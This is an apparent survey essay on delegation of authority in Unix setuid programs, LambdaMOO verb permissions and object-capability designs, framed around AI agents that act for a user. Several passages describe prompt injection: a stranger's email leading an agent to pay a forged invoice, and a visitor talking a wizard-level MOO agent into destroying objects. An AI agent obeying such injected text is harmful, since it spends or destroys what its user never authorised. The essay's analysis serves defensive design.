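The call returns success in every case. A programmer who has learned to drop root's authority with one line of code may use the same line in a program that belongs to Alice. On Linux, Alice's ID then remains as the saved ID, so an attacker who takes over the program can restore it.

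Chen and colleagues first read the source code of the three systems, but found this slow and easy to get wrong. They then wrote a program that put a process into each combination of IDs, tried every call and recorded the result. Three 32-bit IDs allow 2^96 combinations, far too many to test. But the systems only copy IDs and compare them with one another and with zero, root's ID, so all ordinary users are interchangeable. The simplest model, with root and one other user, has only eight states. The program's results corrected several mistakes in the model they had drawn up by hand. They also found errors in the manuals of FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and a bug in Linux that could leave a process with root's access to files after it had given up root's other privileges.

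Two of their cases come from sendmail, a common mail server. Version 8.10.1 started with root's authority and dropped it before doing anything risky for a user. A bug in Linux allowed a user to start sendmail with a separate privilege flag turned off. In that state, setuid() changed only the effective ID and left root as the saved ID, but still reported success. The developers later made sendmail safer by giving it the rights of a special mail group instead of root's. But the call for dropping a group's rights removes them completely only when root makes it. Sendmail no longer ran as root, so it kept the mail group as its saved group ID. In both cases an attacker still had to take over sendmail by some other means, but dropping the authority was meant to limit the damage from such a takeover.

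Chen and colleagues recommend a newer call that sets all three IDs explicitly. They also say programs should drop group rights before user rights and check the result every time. Six years later, Tsafrir and colleagues, who included one of the original three researchers, found that this advice ignored supplementary groups, the additional groups to which a user belongs. A set-user-ID program inherits these groups from whoever runs it, so it can have one person's user ID and another's groups. To see how common such mistakes still were, Tsafrir and colleagues looked for a new one and found it in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim.

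### File descriptors: passing on one right

Unix does have a way to pass on a single right. When a process opens a file, the system checks the permission bits and returns a numbered file descriptor, which the process uses for later requests to read or write. The system does not check the bits again at those requests. A process can leave a descriptor open for a program that it starts, or send it to another running process over a Unix-domain socket, a local channel between programs.

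Bob can't change the permission bits on Alice's file, but he can open it for reading and send the descriptor to one of Carol's processes. The descriptor lets Carol read that file, but not write to it or read Alice's other files. A process that hasn't received the descriptor can't use its number, because the system keeps a separate descriptor table for each process. A descriptor therefore behaves much like a capability, and Capsicum, a later extension of FreeBSD, builds on this similarity.

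It also offers another way to avoid the access() race. Dean and Hu describe a set-user-ID program that starts a child process to open the file. The child permanently gives up the borrowed authority, opens the file as the user and sends the descriptor back, so the parent never has to open a name that the user supplied. They object that starting a process for each file is relatively slow.

Descriptors have limits as a means of delegation. Carol can't save one to disk for next week, because it lasts only as long as some process holds it. Alice can't revoke it by changing the file's permission bits, because the system has already checked them. No log shows that Bob passed it on. Most programs expect a file name, so somebody has to rewrite them to accept a descriptor.

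### Later repairs

The most familiar addition is sudo, a set-user-ID program that runs a command as root or another user. An administrator's configuration file determines who may run which commands, and sudo logs who ran them. This provides some of the limits and the record that set-user-ID lacks. But the administrator decides what to grant, and the command still runs with all the authority of the user it runs as.

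Kim and Zeldovich's UserFS, a 2010 prototype for Linux, adds the missing sub-user by letting any user create further user IDs. Each new ID has a parent, the user who created it, and appears as a file in a special directory. A process that has a descriptor for that file can switch to the ID, and can pass the descriptor to another process. The system logs each new ID, so an administrator can later find out who was responsible for it. Deleting an ID also deletes its children and stops every process running under any of them.

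Alice could create one ID for her email agent and another for her payment agent. The payment agent could in turn create one for a bank-transfer agent. She could then see which of them had done what, and stop one without disturbing the rest. These are the two conditions that separate delegation from impersonation, and Linux already had nearly everything needed to meet them. UserFS took fewer than 3,000 lines of code in the kernel, and the applications needed few changes:

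| Application | Lines changed or added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DokuWiki, a wiki | about 80, plus a 160-line login program | Each wiki user has a separate user ID. |
| Command-line tools | about 300 | Users can start any program under a new ID. |
| ssh-agent, which holds login keys | 2 | The user's other programs can't read the keys from its memory. |
| FTP server | 50 | The server no longer runs as root. |
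| Chromium browser | one call replaced, lines not counted | The part that displays pages has no access to files or the network. |

To test the benefit, Kim and Zeldovich put their changes into an old version of DokuWiki with six known vulnerabilities. Attacks on five of them failed because the faulty code no longer had the rights to do damage. The sixth was a cross-site request forgery, in which the request arrives with the right user's credentials, so a separate ID for each user makes no difference. Fetching a page took 61 milliseconds instead of 45, mostly because the login program had to start each time. UserFS protects only what the operating system manages, so it can't separate the rows of a database or the payments in a bank account.

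Linux took a different course, adding two mechanisms that ordinary users can use without an administrator. User namespaces, which ordinary users have been able to create since 2013, give a group of processes their own view of user IDs. A process can appear to be root inside the namespace while having only Alice's rights outside it. Landlock, added in 2021, lets a process permanently give up access to parts of the file system for itself and every program it starts. Landlock gives Alice attenuation without a new principal, because a confined agent can reach fewer files but still acts under her user ID.

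### AI agents on a desktop

On today's systems, Alice has three main ways to run her email agent.

| Arrangement | What it offers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Under Alice's user ID | The agent works at once with all her files and programs. | Any limit on the agent, and any way to tell its actions from hers |
| Under its own account | Logs and permission bits distinguish the agent from Alice. | Easy access to her files, and any record that it acts for her |
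| In a sandbox under her user ID | The system blocks files and network connections outside set limits. | A separate name for the agent in the logs |

The second arrangement looks most like delegation. A forum post, *are SOTA configuration languages sufficient for AI proliferation?*, sketches it with Nix, a tool for describing a computer's configuration in a file. One Linux user stands for the human and another, with fewer rights, for the agent. The post says this takes no new ideas, but expresses doubt about how well Linux keeps track of who delegated to whom. That doubt is justified, because Linux treats the two users as unrelated accounts, and only whoever wrote the configuration knows that one acts for the other.

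Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's own machine, and their makers have tended to use sandboxes. In 2025 OpenAI's Codex used Landlock on Linux, and Anthropic's Claude Code used bubblewrap, a program that builds sandboxes out of namespaces. On macOS both used Apple's Seatbelt. Such a sandbox can restrict an agent's writes to one project's folder and block its network connections. This suits programming, where most of the harm an agent might do involves files and commands, better than it suits Alice's payment. The agent needs a connection to the bank, and once it has that and her credentials, the sandbox can't allow a payment of 180 dollars while blocking one of 18,000.

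The essay *Delegation as an OS Primitive* (April 2026) proposes that operating systems represent delegation explicitly, using a credential with five parts: actor, delegator, scope, confirmation state and provenance. For Alice's invoice, the actor would be the payment agent, the delegator would be Alice, and the scope would be one vendor and 200 dollars. The confirmation state could show whether Alice had approved this payment, and the provenance could show that the request came from the email agent, which got it from a stranger's message. In a Unix set-user-ID program, the effective and real user IDs are rough equivalents of the actor and the delegator, but Unix has no equivalent of the other three parts.

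The essay expresses doubt that a system can state the scope, and Unix gives reason to share it. A kernel can compare user IDs and file names, but it has no representation of vendors or dollars. Ritchie avoided the problem by letting the owner write the limit as a program. That works for the payment, where the program has to compare a name and an amount. A program to limit an agent that Alice has told to "deal with my mail" would be much harder to write.

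## LambdaMOO: programs that run with their author's authority

On Unix, most programs run with the authority of whoever starts them, but set-user-ID programs run with their owner's authority. Every program in LambdaMOO similarly runs with its author's authority. LambdaMOO is a text-only shared world that Pavel Curtis opened in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. People connect over a network, type commands such as "take yellow bird" and read what happens around them. They can also program the things they build, and other people's programs can call theirs. *yduJ's MOO Lore Pamphlet*, written by a user under the character name yduJ, puts the number of users at about 8,000, often with 250 logged in at once. Because so many strangers' programs call one another, the choice of whose authority a program uses affects nearly everything that happens there.

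### Owners, permission bits and wizards

The *LambdaMOO Programmer's Manual* (Curtis, 1997) describes a database of numbered objects, which represent players, rooms, toys and everything else. Users can add properties and verbs to an object. A property stores a value, such as the channel of a radio, and a verb is a program, usually one that carries out a typed command. A new object inherits the properties and verbs of its parent, so one person can write a generic radio and others can make their own radios from it.

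Objects, properties and verbs each have an owner and some permission bits. The "r" and "w" bits let people other than the owner read and write. An object's "f" bit, for "fertile", lets other people create children of it. The object that represents a player has two more bits. The programmer bit lets the player write verbs, and the wizard bit lets the player do almost anything, like the superuser on Unix. Only a wizard can set either bit.

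Any program can refer to an object by its number, such as "#495", so the number doesn't protect the object. When a program tries to change a property, the server checks the property's owner and permission bits against the person whose authority the program runs with. Except in some wizards' programs, that person is the owner of the running verb, regardless of who called it. The owner is usually the verb's author, though a wizard can assign a different one. Turning on a verb's "w" bit is therefore dangerous, because it lets other programmers rewrite the verb and so do anything its owner can.

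### Why the caller's authority would be worse

yduJ explains the choice with a wind-up toy. She wrote a generic toy, with verbs that wind it up and let it run down, and a player called Eiram made a child of it named Wind-Up Sushi. When someone winds the sushi, the server could in principle use the authority of any of three people. Each choice puts a different person at risk.

| Whose authority the verb uses | In the example | Who is at risk |
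|---|---|---|
| The person who gives the command, as on Unix | Whoever winds the sushi | That person, if yduJ has hidden something harmful in the verb |
| The owner of the object | Eiram | Eiram, for the same reason |
| The owner of the verb, as in LambdaMOO | yduJ | yduJ, if a caller can get the verb to misuse her authority |

On Unix, as yduJ points out, the cat program, which displays files, runs with the authority of the person who types "cat file", not the person who wrote the program. Someone who tampers with cat can therefore act with the authority of everyone who runs it. LambdaMOO's rule protects callers from this kind of Trojan horse. In yduJ's judgement the rule is "somewhat less flexible, but more secure", and she tells Unix users to think of verbs as always running set-user-ID.

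LambdaMOO needs this protection more than Unix does, because players don't choose most of the programs they trigger. When someone speaks, each object in the room runs its "tell" verb, which anyone may have written. Under Unix's rule, a wizard who spoke would give a wizard's authority to the author of every object in the room.

LambdaMOO's rule puts authors at risk because every verb they write runs with all of their authority. Tymshare's compiler, for example, would work badly as a verb. With only its owner's authority, it could record its statistics but could not write debugging output to a customer's own object. If the customer instead named the billing record as the destination, and the compiler's owner also owned that record, the write would succeed. The rule removes the confusion between two sources of authority, but a customer could still cause the compiler to misuse its owner's authority.

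### The radio that would not change channel

Curtis reports a case in which the rule gave a verb too little authority. A player called Ford built radios, and yduJ wanted one. Ford made his generic radio fertile so she could create a child of it. The radio had a "channel" property, which Ford's verbs changed when someone turned the selector. On yduJ's radio, turning the selector produced only a permissions error.

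The cause was the "c" bit, which is on by default and determines who owns a property on a child object. With the bit on, the child's owner owns the inherited property. yduJ therefore owned the channel on her radio, but the verb for changing it ran with Ford's authority. Ford switched off the bit on the generic radio's channel, and yduJ made a new radio. Ford owned the new radio's channel, so the selector worked.

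As a result, yduJ owned her radio, but her own verbs could only read its channel. Only Ford's verbs could set it, and he could retune her radio whenever he liked. Ford had this control because he wrote the code, and yduJ could end it only by destroying the radio or giving it a different parent.

The wind-up toy needed the same repair, but for only one property. The toy's "wound" property records how far it is wound, and yduJ's verbs have to change it, so she had to own it on every child. But Eiram had changed the message that players see when his toy stops to "spasms once and stops spinning", and he would probably not want yduJ to be able to rewrite it. A programmer therefore has to decide for each property, before anyone makes a child, whether the author or the child's owner will need to change it.

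Splitting ownership this way can also be useful. Every player object has a property that stores the player's encrypted password. A wizard owns that property, and its "c" bit is off, as are the bits that would let others read or write it. Players can't read or write even their own, so they can change their password only through a wizard's verb, which encrypts the new one properly.

### Who is asking?

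A verb that acts with its owner's authority for anyone who calls it must often check who the caller is. LambdaMOO provides several ways to do this. The variable "player" contains the person whose command started the current task, and it normally stays the same when verbs call other verbs. The variable "caller" contains the object whose verb made the current call. The function caller_perms() returns the person whose authority that verb has.

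Mercer (1995), in *Writing Secure Verbs*, shows what can happen when a verb checks the wrong one. Loro, a lazy wizard, writes a verb that can destroy any object, and lets other programs call it. The verb first checks that "player" is someone with control over the object it belongs to, such as Loro. The attack then takes four steps:

1. Semli, a sneaky programmer, builds an object with a "tell" verb, which runs whenever someone in the same room speaks.
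2. The "tell" verb calls Loro's verb and asks it to destroy everything Loro owns.
3. Semli leaves the object in Loro's room.
4. Loro connects and says something. Semli's verb runs and calls Loro's, which finds that "player" is Loro and destroys Loro's objects.

Semli's verb could not have destroyed anything itself, because it had only Semli's authority. Loro's verb did so with a wizard's authority, which makes it a confused deputy. At the moment of its check, the possible answers were these:

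| Source of the answer | What it identifies | Result in Semli's attack |
|---|---|---|
| player | The person whose command started the task | Loro |
| caller | The object whose verb made the call | Semli's object |
| caller_perms() | The person whose authority the calling verb has | Semli |
| callers() | Every verb still waiting in the chain of calls, with the authority of each | Semli's verb, then any others that led to it |

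The value of "player" was correct, because Loro had started the task by speaking. But Loro had not asked anyone to destroy anything, and starting a chain of calls does not show that someone wanted every step in it. The bank in a cross-site request forgery makes a similar mistake when it takes a cookie from Alice's browser as proof that Alice ordered the transfer. Mercer notes that if Loro's verb had checked caller_perms(), it would have found Semli and refused.

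yduJ describes a milder version of the trick, after some hesitation about whether to publish it. She gives her own character a "tell" verb that waits for a particular enemy to make a noise. It then calls the verb of a toy that hits people with a carrot. The toy uses "player" to decide who is swinging the carrot, so the enemy appears to hit himself. She accepts this use of "player" in a toy, since it is right 99 per cent of the time. For security she calls it "basically completely useless", because the remaining cases are the ones in which someone is trying to cheat.

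Suppose Alice's two agents were LambdaMOO characters and she had written a verb that pays invoices. She asks the email agent to summarise her mail, and a stranger's message leads it to call the payment verb directly. If the verb checks `player`, the value is Alice and the verb pays. If it checks `caller_perms()`, the value is the email agent and the verb refuses, because Alice lets only the payment agent call the verb.

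That check still covers only the immediate caller. If the email agent passes a forged invoice to one of the payment agent's verbs, and that verb calls Alice's, caller_perms() returns the payment agent and the payment goes through. The function callers() would also show the email agent, which Unix's two user IDs could not do. But it would not show the stranger, who contributed text rather than a verb. It also omits any verb that supplied a value earlier and has finished. If a verb schedules a task for later, that task starts a new list of callers, although "player" keeps its old value.

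### Lowering a wizard's authority

Some operations need a wizard's authority even when an ordinary player asks for them. A program without that authority can create objects only for the owner of its code. If yduJ wrote a public verb for making toys, for example, she would own every toy it made. A wizard's verb can create an object that belongs to the player who asked for it, but it also has the authority to change almost anything else in the database.

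The function set_task_perms() deals with this by changing whose authority the running verb uses. According to Curtis, wizards use it to run their verbs with less authority than they themselves have. Typically such a verb passes it the result of caller_perms(), and from then on the server treats the verb's actions as the caller's. If the caller has no right to change a property, the verb can't change it either. When a player types the command directly, no other verb has called this one, so caller_perms() returns #-1 and the verb can safely use "player" instead.

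This resembles the hat-switching that Tymshare added for its compiler, except that in LambdaMOO a wizard's verb can't switch back after taking on an ordinary player's authority. It is no longer running as a wizard, so it can't call the function again to regain its old authority. LambdaMOO also keeps no saved identity for the verb, which rules out the Unix mistake of leaving root's authority in a saved user ID.

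Only wizards benefit from set_task_perms(), because the server lets everyone else name only themselves. If any programmer could name any caller, Trojan horse attacks would be possible again, because Semli's "tell" verb could take on Loro's authority. But the restriction also stops users from lending their authority by agreement. yduJ could not have let Ford's verb use her authority to change the channel on her radio, even though that was all either of them wanted. In LambdaMOO, ordinary users can delegate only by writing a verb that does one thing with their authority and letting others call it.

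Wizards also have to remember to use the function. Until it runs, their verb has all of a wizard's authority, and if they leave it out the verb still works, so ordinary use may never reveal the mistake. Daum (2025) was preparing the first full release of mooR, a successor to LambdaMOO with a related risk. mooR's *Object Verbs* warns that the server all but ignores permission checks when a verb runs as a wizard, and suggests that wizards create a second character without wizard rights and write most of their code as that character. The examples in mooR's *Player Management Functions* use set_task_perms() to "temporarily elevate permissions", the opposite of the purpose Curtis gives. Using it this way gains little, since only a wizard can do it and a wizard can already do nearly everything.

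### What owners and bits could not express

LambdaMOO had no shared ownership and no groups. Ford and yduJ both had good reasons to change the channel on yduJ's radio, but the property could have only one owner, and setting the "w" bit would have let everybody change it. A player had either all of a wizard's powers or none, so a verb that needed only one had to start with all of them.

Programmers filled the first gap with setter verbs. Ford keeps ownership of the channel and writes a verb, say "set_channel", that changes it with his authority. The verb first checks whether caller_perms() is the owner of the radio, so yduJ's programs can change the channel by calling it, while other people's programs get an error. Like a set-user-ID program, a setter can also enforce a limit, such as a range of permitted channels or Alice's 200 dollars.

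Each programmer has to write the check, which is difficult because, as Mercer shows, it must allow for many legitimate callers. Suppose someone writes an improved radio as a child of Ford's, with its own "set_channel" that does something extra and then calls Ford's version. Other people make radios from the improved one. When the owner of one of these radios sets its channel, caller_perms() returns the programmer who wrote the improved version. That programmer doesn't own the radio, so Ford's check refuses a legitimate request.

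Mercer's remedy is to also accept any call from a verb on the same object. The improvement then works, but Ford must now trust everyone who has written a verb for that radio or any of its ancestors. Mercer's guide to writing secure verbs gives two tests that combine the checks. The shorter one has a comparison reversed, so it refuses calls from the same object, which it should accept. The mistake does no great harm, because it denies access instead of granting it.

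In the discussion *Object property rights*, Oda (2020) asked whether ownership by identity had caused a lot of work for wizards, and whether any such world used capabilities instead. Nobody could name an established one. Steven Owens did not recall many problems with ownership and asked for examples. Oda described worlds where everyone with editing rights can change or delete everything, but in LambdaMOO ordinary programmers control only what they own. Michael Munson thought the scheme was too deeply built in to be worth changing. He considered the related language ColdC slightly better because, by default, only an object's own programs can reach its variables. Anyone else has to go through a program on that object, so the setter verb that yduJ recommends becomes the normal way to change a variable.

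### Language models as players

Some recent successors let AI agents join as players. They are small projects, and their documentation describes designs, not results.

DjangoMOO is a version of LambdaMOO written in Python. As DjangoMOO's *How Permissions Work in Verbs* explains, it keeps the rule that a verb runs with its owner's authority, but replaces LambdaMOO's few permission bits with a longer list of named permissions. The "move" permission lets its holder change an object's location. Others cover creating children of an object, changing its parent and changing its owner, and the server checks each of them separately from the general write permission.

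The guide's example is a helper program that moves computer-controlled characters around the world. An administrator gives the helper's account only the "move" permission on each of these characters, so it can't rename them. This attenuates authority better than LambdaMOO does, where a program can move an object only if it runs with the authority of the object's owner or a wizard. The helper can still attempt to move a character anywhere, because the permission covers an operation and an object but not a destination. For the same reason, a permission called "pay" could not express Alice's spending limit.

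The documentation is less clear about who may make such grants. DjangoMOO's *Permissions Reference* restricts four of the permissions to wizards and owners, but the guide grants one of those four to every player. The guide's grant to the helper also comes from an administrator's script, which uses parts of the system that players' verbs can't reach. Players' verbs can grant permissions on objects that the verbs' owners control, but the guide's examples show such grants only to groups, such as "everyone".

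DjangoMOO also changes how a wizard's verb lowers its authority. The verb runs with lower authority only for a marked block of code, then regains its wizard's authority. In the guide's examples, the verb switches to the authority of "player", the person who started the task, rather than that of the calling program. This is correct if that person typed the command. But if another player's program could call the verb during a task that a wizard started, the verb would still have a wizard's authority inside the block.

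DjangoMOO comes with moo-agent, a program that connects a language model to the world as a player. moo-agent's *Running an Autonomous Agent* uses the example of Jeeves, a butler who greets guests in a manor house. In the set-up command, the agent's login name defaults to "wizard", and the sample settings file for Jeeves uses the same name. The operator has to supply the password and can choose another account, but an operator who follows the example gives the agent the right to do anything to any object.

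The model reads everything that Jeeves hears, including what other players say, in the same text as the human operator's instructions, which follow the label "[Operator]:". If a visitor talks the model into destroying an object, the model types the command itself, and the server receives a command from the wizard's account with no other program involved. Checking caller_perms() caught Semli because Semli had to send a verb to make the request, but it can't catch a visitor who only speaks.

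LambdaMOO's players had already learned that its permissions protected stored objects but did not stop a program from displaying false text about what other people were doing. In March 1993, a player called Mr. Bungle used a programmed object to display descriptions of sexual acts in a public room, as if two other players were performing them. The victims and onlookers could at least tell that the descriptions were false, but a language model has to judge whether each line it reads is true.

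The agent's mistakes can also persist across sessions, because it can add rules to its own configuration. Each rule sends a fixed command whenever a line of text matches a pattern, without calling the model again, and remains until someone deletes it. An operator can give the model a list of tools for common building work, but the model can still type other commands, including those that destroy objects or run code. The list makes the work easier, but only the permissions of the agent's account limit its authority.

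generalbusiness-ai's *woah* narrows an agent's reach in a different way. The 2026 project follows LambdaMOO's objects closely and is still in early testing. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools, and log in as a guest or with a wizard's token. The tools they can reach depend on where their character is and which objects it has in focus. Alice could keep the means of payment in a room that her email agent is never allowed to enter. But agents also have a general command that takes the name of any object and verb, so the room protects her money only if the server refuses calls from outside it.

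## Capability systems: passing the right together with the reference

A LambdaMOO program can refer to any object by its number, so the server has to work out whose authority applies to each request. In a capability system, a program can refer to an object only if it holds a capability for that object, and it needs no other permission. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a paper on computers that run several programs at once. According to *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004), they defined it as an object's name paired with a set of access rights.

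### From operating systems to a programming language

Key Logic, a spin-off from Tymshare, developed the capability operating system KeyKOS for IBM mainframes in the 1980s. According to Habitat Chronicles, some customers' processes ran on it for years, through power failures and in a few cases through the replacement of the computer. KeyKOS keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data, so a program can use a capability but can't forge one by writing the right bits.

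Mark Miller's programming language E came out of Electric Communities, a company that wanted to build a virtual world without a central operator, where users could add new kinds of objects. Its designers tested their ideas on the case of a fantasy game next door to a stock exchange. A dwarf's axe had to be able to cut off heads in the game but not on the trading floor, and brigands in the game could not be allowed to steal a visiting trader's shares. Few customers wanted such a world, and the company turned to other products.

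In E, every reference to an object is a capability. A language can work this way only if programs cannot forge references or look inside one another's objects. C++ fails the first condition because a program can turn any number into a pointer. Java meets both, but its standard library lets any code open a file by name, which brings back ambient authority. Programmers who want capabilities in Java have to avoid or wrap that part of the library.

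### Four ways to acquire a capability

A program in such a system can come to hold a capability in only four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** it held the capability when the system started.
- **Creation:** it created the object, and received a capability for it in return.
- **Endowment:** its own creator held the capability and built it in.
- **Introduction:** another program, which held capabilities for both of them, sent it one for the other.

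Habitat Chronicles counts three, because it treats whatever the system itself hands out at the start as endowment.

These rules limit what a delegate can ever reach. We can draw every object as a dot, with a line wherever one holds a capability for another. If Alice introduces Bob to Carol, the new line joins two dots already connected through Alice. Creation and endowment connect a new dot only to its creator and to things its creator could already reach. So if no path joins the payment agent to Alice's medical records at the start, and nobody outside the system adds one, none will ever exist, and Alice can know this without predicting what the agent will do.

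This limit alone is too loose to protect her money. The payment agent needs some path to her bank account, and the lines don't show what it can do there. That depends on the code of the objects in between. Earlier researchers ignored this code and considered only how the lines could change. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that this led to "proofs" that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies.

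### A spending limit as an object

Suppose Alice holds `account`, a capability that can transfer money to anybody. Instead of giving it to the payment agent, she creates a smaller object that stands in front of it:

```
makeVendorPayer(account, vendor, limit):
    remaining = limit
    return an object with one operation:
        pay(amount):
            if amount <= 0 or amount > remaining: refuse
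            remaining = remaining - amount
            account.transfer(vendor, amount)

payer = makeVendorPayer(account, vendor, 200)
```

The agent receives only `payer`. It can call `pay(180)`, which leaves 20 dollars, but it can't read or change the variables `account` and `vendor`. It doesn't supply the payee either. A forged invoice with a criminal's bank details therefore can't redirect the money, although Alice may still pay the real vendor 180 dollars she doesn't owe.

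The check rejects amounts below zero because a payment of minus 500 dollars would otherwise raise the limit. The object subtracts the amount from the limit before making the transfer, so that a second request arriving in the meantime can't spend the same money. A finished version would have to restore the amount if the transfer failed.

The set-user-ID program that Alice could write on Unix would enforce the same limit, but it could also open her mail and photographs. This object holds only her account and the vendor's details, so a mistake in its code can cost her money but can't expose anything else.

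The payment agent can use the same method to delegate further. It creates an object that holds `payer` and allows a single payment of 180 dollars, then gives that object to a bank-transfer agent. Neither Alice nor the bank has to do anything, and both limits apply. Habitat Chronicles lists other conditions that such an intermediary can impose, including an expiry date, a single use or a fee. An intermediary can also combine several capabilities. On a phone, for instance, one object could hold capabilities for the camera, the location sensor, the clock and a signing key, and provide only signed photographs marked with a time and place. An app could then supply photographs as evidence in court without anyone having to trust the app's developers not to alter them.

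A single grant that covers several resources is convenient, but it can undo some of this protection. Bucci and colleagues warn against such grants because the holder must then say separately which resource each request is for. If Alice gave the agent an object that could pay any of her vendors, the agent would have to name one each time, and a stranger's message might supply the name, which would recreate the confused deputy problem. They recommend that the holder derive a grant for only the resource it needs and use that grant in the request.

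### Switching a grant off

Alice can't reach into the payment agent and remove a capability. She can, however, put another object in front of it, which programmers call a caretaker:

```
makeCaretaker(target):
    forwarder = an object that, for any message:
        if target is empty: refuse
        pass the message to target and return the reply
    switch = an object with one operation:
        revoke(): target = empty
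    return forwarder, switch

agentPayer, switch = makeCaretaker(payer)
```

She gives `agentPayer` to the agent and keeps `switch`. After she calls `switch.revoke()`, the agent still has its capability, but every request through it fails. Miller and colleagues trace the method to David Redell's 1974 work.

The caretaker also handles the two awkward cases in Karp's slides on revocation. If Bob has passed his access to Dave, he could only have passed on the forwarder, so Dave loses access when Bob does. If Alice and Dave have each given Bob access to the same resource, he holds two separate forwarders, and Alice can switch hers off without affecting Dave's.

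A simple caretaker controls only the messages that pass through it. If the object behind it returns a reference to something else, such as a bank statement, the agent can keep using that reference after Alice revokes the grant. To prevent this, the caretaker must wrap everything it returns in the same way. A caretaker also cannot undo a payment or recall information the agent has copied.

Each caretaker also adds a step to every request, which could slow a long delegation chain. KeyKOS and EROS, a later system modelled on it, reduce this delay by storing where a chain of forwarders ends.

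### Three old objections

"Capability Myths Demolished" (Miller et al., 2003) argues, against long-standing criticism, that capabilities are not just access control lists in another form, that they can be revoked, and that they can be kept from spreading.

Against the first, they point out that sharing a single right takes more power with an access control list than with a capability. Anyone who can edit one entry on a file's list can generally edit all of it, and so can grant rights to anybody. The holder of a capability can pass on only what it holds. The mistaken view was common, and David Wagner, who studied set-user-ID programs, let them name him as someone who had held it.

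The second objection is literally true, since nobody can take a capability away from its holder, but the caretaker can make the capability useless.

The third objection owes much to an argument that Boebert published in 1984. He imagined a system with two levels of secrecy. To keep secrets from moving down, a program may read files only at its own level or below, and write only at its own level or above. The attack takes three steps:

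1. A low-level program has a capability to write to a low-level file. It stores a copy of this capability in that same file.
2. A high-level program, which may read low-level files, finds the capability there.
3. The high-level program uses it to copy secrets into the low-level file.

The attack works only if a program can store a capability wherever it can store data. Nearly all capability systems keep the two separate, so they can let the high-level program read the file's data without letting it take capabilities out. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that any system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce the secrecy rules. They point out that Karger wrote in 1988 that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to confine programs, but described eight pages later how KeyKOS confined them.

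This reply is convincing for an operating system or a language that controls how capabilities travel. It doesn't cover systems in which a capability is a secret string of characters, because an AI agent that can read the string can include it in any message it sends. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's argument holds wherever a system can't distinguish capabilities from data.

They suspect that the second and third objections persist because teachers often compare capabilities to keys, which people can copy and give to anyone. Both objections would be right if capabilities worked that way. In an object-capability system, however, Alice can give Bob a capability for Carol only if she already has one for Bob, and she can give him a forwarder instead of direct access to Carol. Never connecting Alice and Bob is therefore enough to prevent her from delegating to him.

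### Horton: recording who is responsible

A capability works for whoever holds it, so a request doesn't show who made it. Alice could put a logging object, labeled with the recipient's name and the reason for the grant, in front of each capability she gives out. That is enough when one person controls all the logs. Identifying who made a request is harder when Alice gives Bob a capability for one of Carol's objects, because Bob and Carol may not trust what Alice tells them about each other.

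*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) describes a protocol for this case, called Horton. Each party puts intermediary objects around its own program, which needs no changes. An outgoing intermediary is a proxy, labelled with the party that provides the service. An incoming one is a stub, labelled with the party that makes the requests.

Suppose Carol has a wiki page that Alice may edit, and Alice wants Bob's program to correct it. Alice already has a proxy for Bob and another for Carol. Bob and Carol each have a stub labelled "Alice". The delegation then goes as follows:

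1. Alice's program sends Bob's program a request with Carol's page as its argument. The request actually goes to Alice's proxy for Bob, and the argument is her proxy for Carol.
2. Alice's proxy for Bob asks Carol's stub to create access for Bob.
3. Carol's stub creates a second stub in front of the page, labelled "Bob". It wraps this new stub so that only Bob can open it, and returns the package to Alice's proxy.
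4. Alice's proxy logs that Bob is responsible for carrying out the request, then forwards the request and the package to Bob's stub.
5. Bob's stub opens the package and creates a proxy for the page, labelled "Carol".
6. Bob's stub logs that Alice made the request and delivers it to Bob's program, with the new proxy as the argument.

From then on, Bob's program edits the page without going through Alice. Carol logs the edits as Bob's, and Bob logs any faults in the page as Carol's. If Bob vandalises the page, Carol can shut off the stub labelled "Bob" without affecting Alice's access.

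The wrapping in step 3 has to prevent two frauds. If Carol returned the new stub unwrapped, Alice could use it herself and Carol would blame Bob. Sealing the stub so that only Bob can open it prevents the first fraud, but Alice could still discard Carol's package and send Bob a sealed stub of her own. Bob would then blame Carol for whatever Alice's false page did.

Horton therefore adds an exchange between Bob and Carol. Carol's package contains a function for collecting the stub instead of the stub itself. Bob calls that function with a box that only Carol can open, and the box contains the means of delivering the stub to him. If Alice substitutes her own package, she can't open Bob's box and so can't deliver a false stub.

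Miller, Donnelley and Karp assume that Alice has working connections to Bob and Carol, and don't explain how the first connections come about. Carol can't be sure that Bob is a separate person, since "Bob" may be another name for Alice. Alice also doesn't have to use the protocol. She can give Bob her own access to the page, but Carol will then blame her for what he does, so Alice has a good reason to introduce him properly.

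Carol's stub also has to take part in every introduction. Some systems based on certificates (digitally signed statements of who may do what) let Alice delegate without involving Carol. In the mailing-list thread *A thought on principals* (2025), Karp wrote that certificates make assigning responsibility more direct, and that Horton was designed for capabilities that are object references.

A participant in another mailing-list thread, *Do capabilities work?*, objected that administrators regularly ask who could have read a file, and that capabilities make this hard to answer without a lot of help from the system. The reply cited Horton, which answers part of the objection because Carol's stubs show everyone who has received access through the protocol. Neither the stubs nor an access control list would show people for whom Bob relays requests.

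### Systems built around user accounts

The main practical obstacle to capabilities is that nearly all existing software relies on user accounts. Habitat Chronicles quotes Hardy's joke that the last program anyone writes for a secure capability system is always the layer that lets it run Unix.

Capsicum, which Robert Watson and three colleagues presented in 2010, takes the opposite approach and adds capabilities to Unix. Miller and colleagues had already found that Unix file descriptors were nearly capabilities, with two main differences. A descriptor can stand for another program only through a pipe or similar channel, which limits the kinds of wrapper a programmer can build. Also, ordinary file permissions determine which processes may open the local channel for passing descriptors, so Alice can't rely on capabilities alone to control where descriptors go.

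Help Net Security's *Capsicum* describes a system in which each descriptor can carry more detailed rights than reading and writing. A program can enter "capability mode" and lose access to global namespaces, the sets of names that all programs share. It can then no longer open a file by its full path and has to use the descriptors it holds. Capsicum also provides descriptors for processes, because the usual process numbers form another global namespace.

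Watson, Anderson and colleagues tested the design in *Capsicum* by converting some of FreeBSD's core utilities and Google's Chromium browser. Their system extends the ordinary Unix interfaces, so developers can convert one program at a time. The rest run as before, but without the system's protection. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Capsicum*, Watson says the delegation of rights is driven by the application "and eventually, user". Until users can direct it, Alice depends on the developers of her email agent to restrict the agent.

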